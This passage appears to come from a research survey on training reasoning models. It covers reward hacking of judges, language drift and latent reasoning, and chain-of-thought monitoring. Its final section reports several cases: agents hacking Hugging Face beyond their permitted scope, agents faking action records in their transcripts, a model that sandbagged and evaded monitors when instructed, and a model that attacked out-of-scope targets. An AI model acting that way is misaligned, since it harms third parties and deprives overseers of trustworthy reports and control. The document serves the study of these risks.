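To test whether better preparation would help, Rahman and colleagues continued pretraining a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematics. They then fine-tuned one version on full reasoning traces and another on only the final solutions to the same problems. Only the version trained on traces later improved substantially under majority vote. Fine-tuning on traces without the extra pretraining gave modest gains. This is better evidence that preparation matters than the comparison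 between Qwen and Llama, which differ in many other ways.

He et al. measured how quickly seven models collapsed by counting the steps of majority-vote training before reward accuracy fell below 1%. The models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. They present the step count as a test that takes little compute and needs no correct answers, although their definition of reward accuracy does use them.

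### Why wrong votes can still teach

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the effect of a wrong vote should not be analyzed one question at a time, as in the account so far, where a wrong vote makes a wrong answer more likely. Each update combines many questions, which all change the same weights. They found that, at normal batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

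On this view, the effect of the errors depends on whether those from different questions push the weights in the same direction. Suppose each of 256 questions contributes a push of 0.15 in a shared, useful direction, for a total of about 38. If 77 of them have wrong votes, and each adds an error of size 1 in an unrelated direction, the errors mostly cancel and total only about √77, or 9. If all the errors pointed the same way, they would total 77 and outweigh the useful push.

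Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five models at the start of training. After they corrected for sampling noise, the majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within the margin of error. They then deliberately flipped some of the true rewards. Flipping about 20% at random left the direction intact, but flipping the same share by a shared rule based on response length reduced the cosine between the corrupted and correct updates from about 1 to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31% of the rewards, the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

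This explains an odd result from He and colleagues. They trained a model on six problems, one at a time, with a reward that mostly favoured wrong answers, and its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. Training on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong also improved results on competition mathematics. Runs on up to 128 problems stayed stable, while those on 512 or more collapsed. He and colleagues attribute the difference to a small set changing the model's overall behaviour less.

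The two groups disagree less than they suggest, because they studied different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues followed one model for 20 steps, while the collapses came after hundreds of steps on larger sets. Early in training, the mistakes vary from question to question and cancel out. Once a model starts giving the same kind of output to every question, its errors all go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out however large the batch is.

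Even in the short runs, majority-vote training improved accuracy less than training with true answers did. The majority answer was right on 74.7% of MATH-500 problems at the start. After 20 steps, it was right on 77.2% with majority-vote training and 84.5% with true answers. Wilson and colleagues also found that the errors in successive updates were not quite independent and built up slightly faster than independent errors would.

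### A little outside verification

A modest amount of outside information can recover much of the performance lost when models train on rewards they generate themselves. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that accepts a majority answer only if it passes a formal proof check in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on true answers. In another study, providing true answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

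A third study used a checking tool whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time, which is worse than the filter in the earlier example. Discarding every answer the tool rejected made training worse, but giving more weight to votes the tool approved beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. A weak check can add useful information to a vote even when it is too unreliable to use alone.

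Outside checks are less effective once the model has found a flaw in the checker that it can trigger at will. In a controlled experiment, researchers alternated a flawed checker with a trusted one. Using the trusted checker every ten steps was enough when the flaw had only stalled learning. When the flaw had caused collapse, they needed the trusted checker every second step, and the model still kept triggering the flaw.

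### Self-checks and world models

A model rewarded for answers it approves of resembles the controller that learned to stop simulated monsters from firing. In both cases, an optimiser raises a proxy score and can exploit the proxy's errors if it can find them. Selecting the highest-scoring answers also leads to the optimizer's curse, in which the scores of the selected answers tend to overstate their quality.

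In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested the role of reachability using separate, fixed judges. For each kind of worthless answer, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. A kind that makes up 2% of outputs and is accepted 60% of the time earns more reward than one that makes up 1% and is accepted 90% of the time. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the kind with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted which kind came first in only six of the 12.

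Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where few honest attempts earn a reward and GRPO gives each accepted answer a large advantage. The researchers had taught the model to produce the exploiting answers, and runs without that preparation showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The result therefore predicts which flaw a model will find first, but not how often models find flaws without being taught.

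As with world models, a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to its reliability when another model is trained against it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small judge to compare mathematics answers with the correct ones. The judge became more accurate on static tests, but the model being trained learned to make it accept wrong answers. They saw no sign of this with the original judge, and the trained model reached a higher average score (57.3% compared with 55.6%).

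The comparison with planners no longer holds when the model and its judge share weights. Ha and Schmidhuber's simulation stayed the same while the controller trained, so the controller could only find errors that already existed in it. When a model judges its own answers, training can add new errors to the judge, because an update meant to improve the answers can also make the judgments less strict.

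Freezing the judge prevents this but again gives the model a fixed target that it can learn to exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model exploited a frozen self-certainty scorer after about 100 steps, while a scorer that changed with the model held up for 150 steps. Frozen labels also become less useful for training as the model improves. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the initial model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current model but contributed far less of the useful update.

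A planner's errors occur mostly in unfamiliar situations. Dash and colleagues point out that a self-judge, however, may be most overconfident about the answers the model finds easiest to produce, and those are the most familiar ones. Caution about unfamiliar answers would miss such errors, and asking the same model for more votes would mostly reduce random noise. Correcting them requires information from outside the model, just as correcting a planner's errors requires new real-world data.

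## Reasoning in words compared with reasoning in vectors

A language model already writes its reasoning in ordinary sentences when reinforcement learning begins, whereas MuZero's hidden states started with no meaning. The language prior could therefore keep traces readable even though outcome reward does not depend on readability. How strongly it does so depends on the rewards and on whether training penalizes the model for moving away from the prior.

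### What the penalty preserves

Many training methods maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training and π₀ is a reference model, usually a copy from before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(o)/π₀(o)) over outputs o drawn from π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

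*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for a single prompt, assuming that the model can give every complete output any probability:

1. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the derivation adds the term λ(Σπ(o) − 1) to the objective.
2. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(o) is zero, which gives R(o) − β(log(π(o)/π₀(o)) + 1) + λ = 0.
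3. Solving for π(o) shows that it is proportional to π₀(o) · exp(R(o)/β).

Each output's new probability is its old one times a factor that depends only on its reward. For any two outputs,

π(o₁)/π(o₂) = π₀(o₁)/π₀(o₂) · exp((R₁ − R₂)/β)

Suppose a clear trace and a muddled one both end in the right answer, and the reference model produces the clear one six times as often. If they earn the same reward, the ratio stays at 6 to 1. Among traces with equal reward, the penalty therefore favours the wording that was already more common.

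Now suppose the muddled trace is shorter and a length penalty gives it 0.1 more reward. With β = 0.05, this multiplies its odds by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4. The ratio of clear to muddled becomes 6 to 7.4, and the model writes the muddled trace 55% of the time. With β = 0.2, the factor is 1.6, and the model still writes the clear trace about 78% of the time.

A difference in accuracy between traces matters much less than a difference in reward between two correct outputs. If the clear trace leads to the right answer 80% of the time and the muddled one 90% of the time, the ratio of clear to muddled traces at β = 0.05 falls only from 6 to about 5.3. The best policy can also make the right answer more likely after either trace, which leaves little to gain from changing traces.

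### Training without the penalty

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how, as β approaches zero, the best policy concentrates on the highest-reward outputs among those the reference model could produce. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the correct outputs keep their old proportions relative to one another, so the clear trace still leads by 6 to 1.

A real network may be unable to represent that distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in that case a small β drives training towards a few correct outputs, because any gain in correctness eventually outweighs closeness to the reference model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes but does not replace.

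Some developers drop the penalty. Aghajohari and colleagues set β to zero for best performance, citing recent practice. Every mixture of equally rewarded traces is then equally good, and the prior affects the result only as the starting point for training.

That effect can still be large. For example, a model with one adjustable score per trace might write the clear trace 60% of the time, the muddled one 10% and a wrong one 30%. The average reward is 0.7, so both correct traces have an advantage of 0.3. The policy gradient changes each score in proportion to probability times advantage, which is 0.18 for the clear trace and 0.03 for the muddled one. A step of size 1 raises the ratio of clear to muddled traces from 6 to about 7.

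In this example, the common wording becomes more likely only because the model samples it more often. But if chance favours the muddled trace for a while, nothing corrects the shift. If the muddled trace receives even slightly more reward, the best policy without a penalty writes it every time, whereas the penalty in the earlier example limited it to 55%.

### A proof that drift has no limit

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define a model's language drift as

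LD(π) = E[ KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x)) ]

where P is the unknown distribution of traces and answers that people would write for a prompt x. They prove that training on outcome reward can increase this drift without limit while the average reward never falls. Imitation training can't, because each checkpoint has to stay close to a fixed set of examples. The proofs establish how much drift each kind of training permits, not how much it causes.

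The definition also covers more than readability. A model that always writes the same clear derivation assigns almost no probability to the many other derivations people might write, so its drift is enormous even though anyone can follow its trace.

This matters for Sullivan and Koller's most worrying theorem, that loosening any limit on drift allows a higher reward. The proof moves the model towards always giving the best answer. Since people sometimes answer wrongly, a model that stops making such mistakes drifts even if its traces don't change. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, but argue that on problems where people mostly reason wrongly, unchanged traces followed by right answers must have taken on new meanings. A model could instead write the correct derivations that people produce only rarely, so the theorem doesn't establish that readable reasoning reduces performance.

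### Drift in small models

Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, five times with outcome reward and five times by imitating worked solutions. To measure readability, they cut each trace at ten points and had three other small models guess its final answer without seeing the question. In the last column, a negative number means that readers guessed less well after reinforcement learning than after imitation:

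| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation | Difference in readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after its answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift accompanies the discovery of new behaviour. The Llama and Gemma runs were also less readable to other runs of the same model, which suggests that each run had drifted in a different direction.

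The differences persisted between checkpoints of similar accuracy, so weaker performance doesn't explain them. But the comparison models had imitated tidy solutions, which may have made their traces clearer and accounted for part of the gap. The evidence also covers only one dataset. In one of the drifted traces, the model confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it, which looks as much like poor reasoning as like a new use of words.

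*Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought*, a LessWrong post from a 2025 research programme, describes attempts to produce illegible reasoning on purpose in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Three kinds of pressure had different effects:

- **More random sampling.** At a temperature of 1.5, with a bonus for unpredictable text, words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" spread through the traces while accuracy held steady or rose. The steps that led to the answer remained readable between them.
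- **Token budgets.** As the budget shrank, responses fell to about 180 tokens and accuracy dropped from a peak of 80% to 47%. The researchers found no good examples of reasoning that was compressed, unreadable and still effective.
- **A negative β.** This rewards moving away from the reference model. Models often solved the problem in ordinary language and then added hundreds of meaningless characters. At a low sampling temperature, they often stayed readable throughout.

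In these runs, unreadable text was easy to produce but had no apparent function. The models were small and the runs short, and a commenter expects longer training to teach a model to make some use of any gibberish already in its context. Another commenter saw strange prose when a penalty forced a model to write longer traces, which suggests that padding is one source of such prose.

### Mixed languages and human shorthand

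The best-known case of drift in a larger model is the mixture of English and Chinese in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces. DeepSeek's language reward slightly reduced performance, which Sullivan and Koller interpret as support for their theorem. However, they note that bilingual people also switch languages, so mixing may not be drift.

*The unintelligibility is ours*, another LessWrong post, argues that most odd traces come from pretraining. It tests DeepSeek V3.2 on puzzles about the order of events, each named after an animal. Later parts of the traces dropped verbs and spaces and shortened the animals' names. DeepSeek had trained this model with a length penalty, so the shorthand could have been a new, more compact language.

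The shorthand did not save tokens, however. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" take two. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the full words restored. The occasional Chinese phrases contained a wrong character that sounds like the correct one, a mistake people easily make on a phonetic keyboard. Since the model doesn't use a keyboard, it probably learned the error from text that people had typed.

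On this account, the drop in performance from DeepSeek's language reward isn't evidence of a new language, since banning useful human shorthand would also lower performance. But a few clear examples can't show where all odd wording comes from, and commenters point out that one person's private notes can be unreadable to everyone else. They also cite OpenAI's o3, whose traces repeat strange words in ways that resemble neither shorthand nor ordinary prose.

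### Do the unreadable parts help?

A 2025 paper by Arun Jose reported that DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models often wrote illegible passages, and that their accuracy fell considerably when he removed those passages. If this result holds, the models were using text that people couldn't follow.

*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran part of this work. The original run had obtained R1's outputs from Targon, a company that hosts open models, and the new one used another host, Novita. Both used 100 hard science questions with three samples each, and GPT-4o scored how illegible each trace was:

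| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

On the questions where Targon's traces were least legible, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. The most likely explanation is a fault in how Targon ran the model. Jose largely accepted this explanation in a comment and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims.

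He added that illegible text may still help a model more than no text, even if clear text would help more. The rerun doesn't test this. One can test it by removing the illegible passages, but as with other cut traces, the disturbed format can lower accuracy by itself. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports similar trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and warns about relying on language models to score it.

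Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, avoid such scores by testing whether a trace helps a weaker model. They collected about 84,000 traces from 12 open models and had two small models finish the problems from increasingly long portions of the correct traces. More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, but the correlation was only −0.35, which could easily arise by chance with only 12 models. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, both among the most accurate, ranked first and third for helpfulness, while GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, ranked near the bottom. Its traces were concise and left the weaker models more to work out, so a low helpfulness score can reflect missing steps as well as strange language.

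### How models reason in vectors

In latent reasoning, a network reasons in vectors instead of words. Normally, the network turns the vector from its last layer into a probability for every token, and a program draws one. In Coconut, a method that Meta researchers introduced in 2024, the network skips both steps while reasoning and takes the vector as its next input. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while a vector of 2,000 16-bit numbers can hold 32,000 bits, although a network can't use all of them reliably.

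Coconut's training starts with written solutions. Each stage replaces another written step with vectors, and the model learns to predict the remaining text and the answer. Later methods change how the model learns or produces the vectors. CODI trains one network to reason either in words or in vectors, and pushes its internal state just before the answer to match in the two cases. PCCoT refines several vectors in parallel instead of producing them one at a time. FLaRe uses flow matching to turn random noise into a vector in a few steps.

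A Coconut vector also only loosely fits the definition of a thought action. The network computes the vector instead of sampling it, so the policy gradient has no probability to raise or lower at that step. Training can still adjust the vectors through their effect on later tokens, much as reward shaped the internal plans of the DRC network that plays Sokoban.

### Accuracy and speed

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) measured accuracy and time to answer on a single GPU. CODI kept 94% of the accuracy of written reasoning and was twice as fast. PCCoT kept 91% and FLaRe 97%, and both were 3.9 times as fast as written reasoning.

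This is a large saving for a small loss, but a comparison at equal compute would require giving the written method the same amount of time. Written traces can also be shortened, as Ayoub and colleagues did with their discount. The latent methods were tested mainly on school mathematics problems, using models with at most about 3 billion parameters, so the results may not extend to traces of tens of thousands of tokens.

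The better format also depends on the task. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that written reasoning did better on GSM8K (42.9%), while Coconut did better on ProsQA (97.0%), a test that requires searching through logical relations. The paper's explanation is that a vector can keep several possible paths open, whereas a written token commits the model to one, which helps in arithmetic because it needs exact intermediate results. Coconut's performance was also very sensitive to the order of its training stages.

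In *When Shallow Wins* (2026), written reasoning was 10 percentage points more accurate than latent reasoning, although a measure of how deeply the network computed was almost identical for both. The paper suggests that words guide the computation towards what matters in the problem. Only 20% of the latent sequences resembled a compressed version of written reasoning, so methods for interpreting written steps may not work on latent reasoning.

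Developers can also combine reasoning in words with reasoning in vectors. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) runs a coding model's internal representation through the same layers a second time before producing each token. Using this loop together with written reasoning improved results by more than the sum of their separate gains.

### States without a public meaning

A vector in Coconut has no dictionary meaning, and neither does the hidden state of a world-model agent, but researchers can compare a world model's predictions with what happens. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes a world model as a compression of how the physical world changes, and recommends turning its internal states back into images to find out what the compression lost. For instance, the ball was missing from Thinker's imagined screens of Breakout.

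A latent step in a proof contains no words to read, and there is no later screen to check it against. Researchers would have to use probes to find its meaning, as they did for the DRC's plans, but they would have less idea what to look for than in Sokoban, where they knew a plan would involve boxes and directions.

The language prior does not protect such a state either. Pretraining teaches a network to take tokens as input, not its own output vectors, so the reference model has no established interpretation of those vectors for a penalty to preserve. The vectors get their meaning from the later training, as MuZero's hidden states did.

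### How much a short text can carry

*The Markovian Thinker* provides evidence that words can carry enough information for long reasoning. If they could not, developers would have a strong reason to replace them. In the paper's method, Delethink, a model reasons in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the program deletes everything except the question, the first 100 tokens of the trace and the last 4,000 or so. It also clears the network's stored vectors and recomputes them from the remaining words, so that text must contain whatever the model needs from earlier reasoning.

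Aghajohari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way with up to 24,000 thinking tokens. On three mathematics competitions, it matched or beat a model trained the ordinary way with the same limit, and it solved some problems only after as many as 140,000 tokens. Because the model's input stays short, the computation grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning. For traces averaging about 95,000 tokens, the researchers estimate that training would take one H100 chip 7 months, compared with 27 months for the ordinary method.

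Even without this training, models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did about as well when they carried 1,000 tokens from one chunk to the next as when they carried 7,000. But these models almost never finished when chunks were only 2,000 tokens long, and Qwen3-30B did better on most tests when it carried more text. Delethink roughly matched ordinary reasoning on small crosswords but fell behind on 14 × 14 grids, probably because the model has to keep track of every word it has filled in.

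The result also bears on *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), which proposes as a working hypothesis that reasoning happens in a model's internal states and that the text is often an imperfect report of it. Delethink leaves those states intact within a chunk, so the hypothesis may hold there, but the reasoning also continues from one chunk to the next, where only text carries over.

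A person might still misread text that the model can use. For example, a model that consistently swapped the digits 3 and 4 could continue from its own notes just as well. Aghajohari and colleagues also speculate that a tight limit might teach a model to pack broader ideas into single tokens, which would make the notes harder to read.

### An anchor or a habit

Ordinary language may act as an anchor, because changing how the model writes a word usually lowers reward unless the way it reads the word changes too. Sullivan and Koller cite a hypothesis called RL's Razor, which holds that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model. The failed attempts to train compressed reasoning and the human origin of DeepSeek's shorthand both fit this view.

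One can also regard readable reasoning as a habit that lasts only while the model loses no reward by keeping it. In the earlier example, a 0.1 advantage was enough to favor the muddled trace despite the penalty for departing from the prior, and developers who set β to zero remove that penalty. Length penalties provide a steady advantage of this kind. On new tasks, the model has to move further from the prior anyway, because the prior offers no good solution to copy.

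The evidence from small models favours the anchor in short training runs, since most of the strange text they produced did not contribute to their reasoning. It is weaker evidence about long runs, in which a small advantage has time to accumulate. Larger models don't settle the question because developers rarely disclose everything they did to the traces. In the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, one side attributes readable traces to undisclosed training for readability, and the other objects that this explanation could fit any result. A more decisive test would be a long training run on new problems with published rewards, no pressure on the wording, and regular checks of whether a plain-English paraphrase of the trace leads to the same answers.

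## What developers and evaluators report about frontier models

Frontier models train for far longer than the small models in these experiments. Their developers mostly keep the training tasks and rewards secret, and outsiders can't repeat the training. The evidence about frontier models comes from tests of the finished models, developers' statements about training, and a few outside investigations.

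### How OpenAI tests its models

OpenAI uses the tests that Guan and colleagues introduced in December 2025. A second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the tested model did, and the researchers compare its answer with known labels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, the monitor judges whether a planted hint or similar change influenced the answer.
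- In a process test, the problem has only a few possible solutions, such as proofs that need particular theorems, and the monitor identifies the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts something measurable about the output, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

A monitor may see only the trace, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Guan and colleagues found that longer traces are generally easier to monitor, and OpenAI found the same with its newer models. Monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions.

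Factors other than length also affect how easy a model is to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied some of these tests to a version of the open model Gemma that generates text by diffusion. It was about as easy to monitor as ordinary Gemma, even though it wrote shorter traces on every test. The model never misbehaved on the only public outcome-property dataset, so the comparison couldn't measure how well a monitor would detect misbehavior there.

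### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that its traces were substantially less informative than those of earlier models. At most trace lengths, monitors that read only the trace scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that had access to everything also generally scored lower on Astra, while those that had access only to actions scored higher.

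Most of the decline came from shorter traces, some nearly empty, that left out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length, the gap largely closed in three test environments but remained in two others. One of those two used health questions that came with a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's traces gave reasons that appeared independent of the opinion, much as the loan model gave ordinary financial reasons for decisions based on nationality. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. The influence was therefore easier to find in the answer, which a monitor limited to the trace couldn't see.

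Wording also played a part. On impossible programming tasks, Astra often described a workaround as an ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI doesn't think Astra's wording was necessarily deliberate.

Astra can also complete many more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevents it from reasoning in writing. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that it may be able to complete tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could under this restriction. This weakens one of the main theoretical reasons to expect informative traces, because fewer problems now require the model to write down intermediate results.

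The network's design may have contributed. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which reuses its layers for each token, as LoopCoder-v2 does. This would let the model do more steps of computation per token and leave fewer to do in the trace. Several experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

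### Control over the trace

A model that could write anything in its trace and still solve the problem could mislead a monitor. CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks published in 2026, tests for this ability by pairing benchmark questions with instructions about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. A low score is reassuring because it suggests that the model would also have difficulty disguising its reasoning.

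Longer traces are harder to control, so OpenAI compares traces of similar length. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about how to write the trace 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one physics problem, the models were told to alternate capital and lowercase letters. GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace discussing whether to obey, Sol wrote mostly symbols instead of prose, and Astra complied from the first word. All three chose the right answer. The view that reasoning models can do little to shape their traces on request therefore fits GPT-5.5 well, but not Astra.

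OpenAI is still investigating why Astra's control increased. It found that the increase occurred especially during reinforcement learning, a pattern it had not seen in earlier models. It is "fairly confident" that no significant reward depended directly on the traces, and "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain the increase. The increase was correlated with Astra's ability to work without written reasoning.

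That correlation suggests that a model able to solve a problem without its trace can write anything there and still earn the same reward. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, the score is high partly because the test questions have become too easy to require a trace.

It is also unclear how closely control and monitorability are linked. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of instruction and the kind of monitoring test.

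OpenAI also tested Astra by instructing it to avoid detection. Astra avoided detection better than Sol did, and it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without the monitors detecting it. In a sabotage test, monitors that saw the model's actions did much better than those that read only the trace, and a sensitive monitor with the full record caught almost all of the sabotage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their traces.

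### Training in which graders saw the trace

Outsiders cannot easily assess OpenAI's confidence that it did not reward Astra's traces, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed traces to graders by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three incidents at Anthropic. The largest exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed. An earlier error affected far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training, and a miscommunication exposed traces from Opus 4.

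OpenAI built a system to detect this problem and found it in past training runs of several models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the outputs. OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably did little harm, because access to the trace had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the monitorability score, but did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

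Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with this conclusion. The reviewer estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for the monitorability score to detect.

Suppose a model mentioned misaligned goals in 0.1% of the affected traces, or about 15 in every million outputs, and the grader gave only those traces a lower score. The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so its monitorability score wouldn't change. Developers would then lose a warning that the model had those goals. The reviewer considers this general kind of suppression plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%.

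Whether such a weak signal could change a model depends on how much reinforcement learning the model received, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. In most of OpenAI's experiments, larger numbers of graded traces did not change the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. But a model's habit of occasionally mentioning a goal might change more easily than its general tone.

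Redwood Research also describes ways traces can change without any grader reading them. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, which may pass on uninformative reasoning. Rewarding the final output can also change the trace, because the same weights produce both. The reviewer thinks these effects could easily matter more than the accidental grading. Keeping traces away from graders therefore removes only one source of pressure on them.

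### Traces as evidence of motive

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited outside researchers to find out why. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts with the original traces.

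Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and they had already worked out how to reconstruct the answers. According to their traces, they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had found in the wrong way, so they wanted to learn how it worked. Without the traces, one might have guessed from their actions that they wanted to steal the answers. An analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

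The belief was false. As METR understands it, OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. This false belief explains why they kept looking for another way, which is good evidence that the traces reflected something that influenced their behaviour. The agents also expressed the belief in messages to one another, so this conclusion doesn't rest on the traces alone.

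In the traces, agents also often acknowledged that they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of actions, apparently all small tests. In one of these, the recorded output of a command was fake, but the agent's next reasoning noted that the fake had worked, so the reasoning was more truthful than the action record.

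The agents did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it too. The investigators aren't sure why, but they suggest that the agents may have learned during training not to guard against scorers reading their reasoning traces, since OpenAI tries not to train on those traces. The agents may also have picked this up from the benchmark's paper or other background knowledge.

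The investigation had limits. Some passages were so terse that the investigators weren't sure what they meant. They couldn't read every transcript, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. The model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. OpenAI chose the dates under review, and the investigators agreed with the company not to examine how the behaviour arose in training.

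### Useful traces and true explanations

A trace can help a model solve a problem, and help a monitor predict what the model will do, without truthfully explaining why the model does it. Kambhampati and colleagues made the point about problem-solving, and developers accept much of it. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, leaves open whether traces omit large parts of a model's reasoning. In its experiments, GPT-4o still detected cheating on programming tasks much better when it could read the traces than when it saw only actions and outputs. Detecting cheating requires only that traces differ between honest and dishonest runs, but a trace explains the model's motive only if the stated reason affected what the model did.

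AISI's tests of Astra show why the distinction matters. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra frequently considered in its trace whether a target was within the permitted scope, but often attacked targets outside it. It also frequently considered that the environment might be a simulation. If it attacked only because it correctly believed this, the tests are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real systems. Astra could write the same sentence in its trace whether or not the belief affected its decision, so AISI is running further experiments to find out whether it did. In earlier real incidents, other models wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then exceeded their scope.

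Drawing conclusions from what a trace leaves out is even harder. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans. This is somewhat reassuring, but it would be more so if models had to write down every plan before acting on it. Astra's ability to work without a trace makes the absence of such reasoning less informative.

### Comparisons between models and measures

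Astra and Sol differ in many ways, so the fall in monitorability between them doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A controlled comparison would train two copies of one model with a single difference. OpenAI came close to this when it repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant. Astra's control over its traces increased during training, which is better evidence about reinforcement learning, but this evidence comes from one undisclosed training run.

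The measures also change. OpenAI's 2025 paper used GPT-4o as its monitor, while the Astra tests used GPT-5.6 Sol. A better monitor can raise the score even if the traces stay the same. OpenAI has made comparison easier by adding results from the full set of tests to the system cards of older models, back to o3. It has also published data and code so that other developers can run the tests, although some tests use private or restricted data.

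Different groups also use "monitorability" for different quantities. For tests with an intervention, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) corrects the monitor's hit rate much as Xiong and colleagues do, but does not subtract for false alarms. A monitor that flagged every trace would therefore score a perfect 1 on this measure, but 0 on the one Guan and colleagues use.

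Most of these results come from companies reporting on their own products. OpenAI published unfavourable results about Astra, which makes it less likely that it reports only good news, but outsiders still can't check what it leaves out. Redwood Research's reviewer found OpenAI's account of the accidental grading very reasonable if one gives the company the benefit of the doubt, and "absolutely not convincing" if one assumes that it reports selectively.
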